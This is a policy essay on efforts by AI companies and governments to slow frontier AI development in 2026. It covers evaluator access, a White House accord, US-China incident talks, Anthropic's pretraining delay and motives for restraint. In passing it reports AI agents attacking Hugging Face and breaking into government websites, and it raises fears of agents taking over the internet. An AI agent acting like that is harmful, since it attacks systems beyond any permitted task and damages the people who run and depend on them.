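Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the employees' phrase in September. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

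1. Every leading company admits outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development. One of them is Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from the race whoever is ahead.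 He disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

Evaluators address the problem of secret development, which can make pacing fail in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They could also be the neutral inspectors who would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but only if someone outside the company learned of a breach in time to respond.

Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents and check whether companies keep their commitments. But a report alone carries no penalty, and the first step includes no promise to slow down. A company that left this arrangement would regain some secrecy and lose some trust. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. OpenAI's promise is fairly easy to check, since outside evaluators either have this access or do not.

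The second step, restraining the companies' pace, faces a legal obstacle. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, the authorities may treat them as a cartel, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. The legal risk may partly explain why the companies have made separate promises that mention each other instead of signing a contract. These promises are legally safer than a contract but easier to abandon.

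### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei considers these steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators.

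Five of the six companies had also signed in Seoul. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed in Seoul but did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. Because the accord deals with oversight rather than speed, even Nvidia could sign it. Members don't have to fall behind their competitors and would gain little by leaving, so membership is stable, but in a rather uninteresting way. An auditor may discover that a company has broken its commitments, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

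A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither country promised to hold back. The channel could still be useful, because a country that mistakes an accident for an attack or a breakout might start a real conflict in response. If the two countries later agree to restraint, they will need a way like this to handle false alarms. But each will see only the incidents that the other chooses to report.

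Amodei supports the talks and also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions would make an agreement like Gan's last longer by giving the leader more time to respond to a breakout, but they would also give China less reason to sign. Amodei would ask China for restraint while denying it technology, whereas Stafford and Trager's pact offers technology in return for restraint.

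Competition with China also limits how far American companies can slow down among themselves. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. On this view, the case for going slowly holds only while the United States keeps its lead. The Toda Peace Institute objects that coordination among democracies is not enough if the risks are as large as Amodei believes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

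### What changed in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He stressed that no security incident had caused the delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the earlier pauses. The delay may last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safeguards by January.

However, the delay also serves Anthropic's own interests. One purpose is to protect its models better against theft, which would make Anthropic lose its lead as well as endanger others. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Rivals would find the delay hard to verify, because only Anthropic knew when it had planned to start.

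Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research. It is meant to stop AI systems from building ever better successors faster than humans can examine them. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

How much this would slow development depends on how often new models appear. If a company normally takes six months to produce each model, and the wait delays the next one by its full length, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8 percent and a 60- to 90-day wait by 33 to 49 percent. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. The voluntary measure would therefore cause a short enough delay for one company to try it alone, but the legal version would put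 a company at a serious disadvantage if its rivals did not have to obey it.

Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and argues that voluntary rules are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His proposed law would let regulators block a model above a certain level of capability if its safeguards had not kept up, with the exact thresholds left to a government agency. An American law could solve the enforcement problem that weakens treaties, but only among companies subject to that law.

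OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the industry could raise as its safety methods improve. Before moving to a higher level, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate for the risks at that level. UA.News points out that OpenAI, unlike Amodei, does not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

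OpenAI also suggests measuring a model's intelligence by its *perplexity*, which shows how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. A shared measure would help, since the experiments on climate thresholds suggest that parties cooperate better when they know where the danger begins. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Even if they all calculated it the same way, the figures would not show at what level a model becomes dangerous.

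### Competing explanations

The companies say they act as they do because they fear a disaster. The employees' letter gives this some support, because many of its signatories work on the technology and would benefit from its success. The companies' willingness to accept rules that would bind them as well as their rivals also supports it. But they are still racing to build more capable systems. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example from the front encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

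Liability and public pressure better explain the timing of the first three pauses, since each followed an incident. According to a Euronews report cited by UA.News, agents from the two companies had broken into government websites in the United States and Australia. Lotz adds that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. A company that expects new laws has good reason to look responsible and to help write them.

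Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get such rules. In October 2026, a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress gave critics more to cite. One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the bill's provisions on federal law overriding state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, and that they lose influence when the public starts to care about an issue.

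Amodei's November proposals only partly fit this suspicion. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier, let states pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for damage even if they had followed the rules. An incumbent interested only in protecting itself would be unlikely to ask for all of this. But a slower race tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies, and a challenger could become subject to the rules just as it was catching up.

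Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, has argued that slowing down could also save the companies money, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay. The rise is only weak evidence that investors were not worried about the delay, because a broker also recommended the shares that day and their price had already been recovering.

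A few months of conduct can't show whether a company calls for a slower race out of fear of disaster, public pressure or a wish for protection from competitors, because all three motives predict much the same behaviour. If the three seemed equally likely at first, and would lead a company to make that call with a probability of 90, 80 and 70 percent respectively, hearing the call would change their probabilities only from 33 percent each to 38, 33 and 29 percent. A company can also have more than one of these motives.

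A situation in which the explanations predict different choices would be more informative. Anthropic may face one in January, when it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining. If it waited longer while its rivals continued and public attention had moved elsewhere, neither outside pressure nor a wish to protect its lead would explain the decision well.
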